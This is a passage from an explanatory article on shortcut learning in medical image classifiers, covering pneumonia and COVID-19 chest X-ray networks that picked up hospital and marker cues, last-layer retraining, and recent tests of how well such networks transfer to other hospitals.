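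Another network correctly identified which Mount Sinai department had taken each of the 6,254 portable images in the test set. The inpatient wards and the emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were stored with their colours inverted, which the researchers noticed only afterwards. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department is a weak cue for disease. By the same arithmetic as for hospitals A and B, a classifier that used only the department would have an AUC of about 0.51, because the rates are similar and most of the images come from the wards. This cue therefore can't account for the AUC of about 0.80 inside Mount Sinai.

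### Changing the disease rate on purpose

The three hospital systems differ in many ways. To isolate the effect of disease rate, Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the two hospitals varied. The third column below is calculated from the disease rates.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
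|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease in the training images, the higher the network scored on new images from the same two hospitals. None of this gain carried over to Indiana. The network trained on equal disease rates at both hospitals had the lowest score on pooled images from those hospitals and the highest on images from Indiana, and its two scores were nearly equal.

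The inflation of the pooled score is well established, since it appears in both directions and grows with the imbalance. The imbalance may also have made the networks worse in Indiana, where all four unbalanced networks scored lower than the balanced one. This is less certain because, with 39 cases, the margins of error overlap.

### COVID-19 detectors and worst-case confounding

In 2020 many teams trained networks to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Images of the new disease were scarce, so the teams typically took positive cases from one collection and negative cases from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (preprint 2020, journal version 2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee call this near worst-case confounding, because any difference between the two collections correlates perfectly with the label.

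They built their dataset in the usual way, taking 408 positive images from an online repository of figures from scientific publications and using the NIH images as negatives. The networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Performance presumably means the distance above an AUC of 0.5, so a network with an AUC of 0.95 on the original sources would have about 0.73 on the Valencia images.

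Simpler models, including a logistic regression, showed the same drop, so network size did not cause it. The drop also remained when the team counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the image, so a difference in what the label meant did not explain it either.

They then trained on the Spanish images, where the positives and negatives came from the same region and the same research team had published both. This should have reduced the confounding, but these networks lost about as much performance when tested on the first dataset. The negatives all came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different years.

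Heatmaps of the pixels that most affected the networks' predictions often highlighted side markers, image corners and the diaphragm as well as the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues took one positive and one negative image and swapped their side markers. The network's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually appear in the positive collection, raised the odds by a factor of about 700. These results come from single images, but they test the cues directly, which Corbetta and de Jong did not do for the repetition cue.

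A test at a new hospital can also overstate how well a network detects disease, because some spurious cues work in more than one place. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed from front to back or from back to front, at hospitals they were not trained on. If men are overrepresented among COVID-19 patients everywhere, a network can score better by recognising sex, without detecting any sign of the disease. The researchers conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. This goes a little beyond the evidence, since they measured the half of the performance that was lost at a new hospital, but not how much of the remaining half came from cues like these.

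The direct danger to patients was probably small. The Allen School (2021), the University of Washington department where the three work, quotes DeGrave as saying clinical use of these models is "rare or nonexistent", though at least one model had been installed in several hospitals, possibly only for research.

Later work suggests that careful data collection reduces the problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect a single property, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the positive images from the negative ones, that property is a possible shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and none in three collections curated by medical professionals. The method can find only the properties it tests for.

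### Why training favours the easy cue

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on new data of the same kind as the training data but fails under changed conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The training stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A fully connected network learns to use position, and its accuracy falls to chance when the shapes can appear anywhere. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the training pictures, so the data do not determine which one the network will use.

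They give two reasons why training tends to settle on the easy cue. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of the weights, favours simple functions. Also, once a simple cue classifies the examples well, the usual loss is small and training changes the weights very little. For one image, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, so it is close to zero when that probability is close to 1.

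How much the classifier gains from learning signs of illness depends on how well the hospital predicts disease. If the classifier gives every patient the average disease rate of 15.5%, the mean loss is 0.431. Using each hospital's own rate lowers the loss to 0.333. The network can reduce it further only by finding signs of illness in the images, so training still favors learning them. If instead every ill patient were at A and every healthy one at B, identifying the hospital could bring the loss almost to zero, leaving almost nothing to gain from the signs of illness.

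The pneumonia networks were in the first situation and the COVID-19 networks in the second. The jointly trained pneumonia network had an AUC of 0.805 inside Mount Sinai, where recognising the hospital is no help, and 0.815 in Indiana. Geirhos and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the pneumonia result as a reasonably good prediction made "without learning much about pneumonia at all".

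More data of the same kind does not help, because the two disease rates would stay the same. Geirhos and colleagues note that shortcuts rarely disappear just because a dataset grows. Changing the network can help if the shortcut is known. For example, a convolutional network could not have used position in the star and moon task.

### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on a spurious cue may still have learned the right one. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks to separate waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background, water or land. Accuracy was 73.8% on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. Even a network trained only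 on matching backgrounds improved from 38.4% to 94%.

The last layer of a classifier computes a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers produce. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that the earlier layers did produce the bird features, but that the last layer gave too much weight to the background. They therefore kept all the earlier layers and trained a new last layer on a small set in which every combination of label and background was equally common, so that the background no longer predicted the label.

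| Task | Spurious cue | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Blond or not | gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences | words such as "not" | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | groups mentioned | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

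The average falls because it reflects the mix of groups in the training data, where the spurious cue works.

The bird networks had been pretrained on ordinary photographs, so some of their bird features may come from that earlier training. Another experiment avoided this problem. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a harder image in the bottom half, and the label depended on the bottom half. When the two halves always agreed in training, the network relied entirely on the digit and got 0% accuracy on pictures where they disagreed. Training a new last layer still recovered high accuracy if the bottom half showed other digits or clothes. Recovery was poor for cars and trucks, which are much harder to tell apart than a 0 and a 1, unless the halves sometimes disagreed in training.

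In the COVID-19 collections, as with the cars and trucks, the hospital is very easy to recognise, the disease is subtle, and the hospital always predicts the disease label. Building the balanced set would also require ill and healthy patients from each source, which those collections lacked. The method looks more promising for the pneumonia networks, because both hospitals had patients of both kinds and the networks had evidently learned some signs of the disease.

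Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the retrained network remains susceptible to spurious correlations. The new layer can only reweight the features it receives, so if a feature mixes signs of disease with traces of the hospital, changing its weight cannot separate them.

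### When pooling hospitals helps

Adding a second hospital to the training data can make cues unreliable if they work only at the first, as a varied training library does for tipping-point classifiers. It also exposes the network to images from more machines and more kinds of patients. Zech and colleagues' jointly trained network scored 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 and 0.756 for networks each trained at a single hospital. Pooling may well have helped, but the small number of cases makes this uncertain.

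Pooling images from several hospitals also lets a classifier use the hospital itself as a cue for disease, and the cue is stronger the more the hospitals' disease rates differ. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek therefore advised that each institution should contribute both positive and negative cases. This prevents the hospital from predicting disease perfectly, but both of Zech and colleagues' hospitals contributed both kinds of cases, and their disease rates still differed enough for the hospital alone to reach an AUC of 0.861.

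Equalising the pneumonia rates removes the cue but can waste a lot of data. To bring Mount Sinai's rate down to the NIH's 1.2% while keeping all its healthy patients, the team would have had to discard about 98% of its 14,515 pneumonia images. Retraining only the last layer on a balanced set wastes less data, since the earlier layers still learn from every image.

Another approach is to train the network so that its output does not depend on the cue. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek, Lee and a colleague did this for a pneumonia classifier, where the cue was whether the X-rays passed from front to back or from back to front. Front-to-back images are common for patients too ill to stand, so the direction correlates with disease. The resulting network did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary one. But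 the method works only if the cue and the disease vary separately. If all the positives come from one source, making the output independent of the source also keeps the network from detecting the disease.

### Tests in 2025 and 2026

The source hospital is still easy to identify from the images in current datasets. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) used a network to distinguish images from four large public collections, three American and one Spanish. It did so almost perfectly, even though they kept only back-to-front images to remove one known difference. They also trained seven network designs on each collection and tested them on the others. Performance dropped substantially, with larger drops in the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve than in the AUC.

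The larger drops don't necessarily mean that the networks became much worse at recognising disease, because both of those measures depend on how common the disease is. Suppose a classifier finds 80% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. If 30% of patients are ill, 77% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.79. If 1% are ill, only 7% of its alarms are correct and its F1 score is 0.14, although its accuracy on ill patients and on healthy patients hasn't changed. The lower figure is still the relevant one for a doctor who has to deal with the false alarms.

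In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (November 2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a vision transformer and a DenseNet-121, the design that Zech and colleagues used, on NIH images. They tested both networks at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each comparison below averages over the findings that both sites label.

| Network | NIH | Stanford | NIH | Hanoi |
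|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.857 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.893 |
| Vision transformer | 0.844 | 0.803 | 0.817 | 0.886 |

The AUC fell by 0.03 to 0.04 at Stanford and rose by 0.06 to 0.07 in Hanoi. The rise does not mean that the networks work better in Vietnam, because a network scores higher when fewer test labels are wrong. A program extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while five radiologists agreed on the Hanoi labels. Radiologists also agreed on the Stanford labels, so the same effect may hide part of the loss there.

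The networks' yes-or-no answers transferred much worse than their rankings. A classifier reports a finding when its score passes a threshold, which Chapagai and colleagues set using NIH images. For edema (fluid in the lungs), DenseNet-121 detected 42% of the cases at the NIH but only one of 121 at Stanford, although its AUC for edema at Stanford was above 0.82. If every score at a new hospital is lower by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but hardly any patients reach the old threshold. Zech and colleagues could not have seen this problem, because they chose a new threshold on each test set so that the network detected 95% of the cases. A hospital can do the same if it has enough of its own labelled images.

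DeGrave and colleagues recommended requiring heatmaps and similar tools before clinical use. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps can warn of individual errors. They added a measure of how strongly each map concentrated on the chest to a warning system based on the score's distance from the threshold. The heatmaps never raised the system's AUC for detecting errors by more than 0.011. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi they lowered it, because concentrated maps were slightly associated with errors at the NIH and with correct answers in Hanoi. The distance from the threshold was more useful. Keeping only the half of the Hanoi alarms with scores farthest from the threshold reduced the share that were false from 57% to 42%. Heatmaps can still help researchers find a shortcut across many images, which is how DeGrave and colleagues used them.

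These results do not show that the gap between hospitals has narrowed since 2018. The drop at Stanford is smaller than those between the NIH and Mount Sinai, but the findings and labels differ, and the network design and training images are largely the same as in 2018. A gap can also appear within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on two groups of patients from the same institution, collected over overlapping periods. Its AUC was 0.76 on the group that had supplied the training data and 0.67 on the other.

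Large networks pretrained on many medical images might transfer better, since their training images come from more machines and more kinds of patients. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a benchmark from October, compares six such models with two ordinary convolutional networks when the patients change from adults to children. It calls itself the first systematic comparison of its kind and says that the models' behaviour under this change "remains poorly characterized". Moving from adults to children changes the anatomy as well as the source of the images, so even a good result would not show how the models do at a new hospital. In the rice photographs described earlier, the performance of the pretrained DINOv2 dropped about as much between collections as that of the smaller networks.
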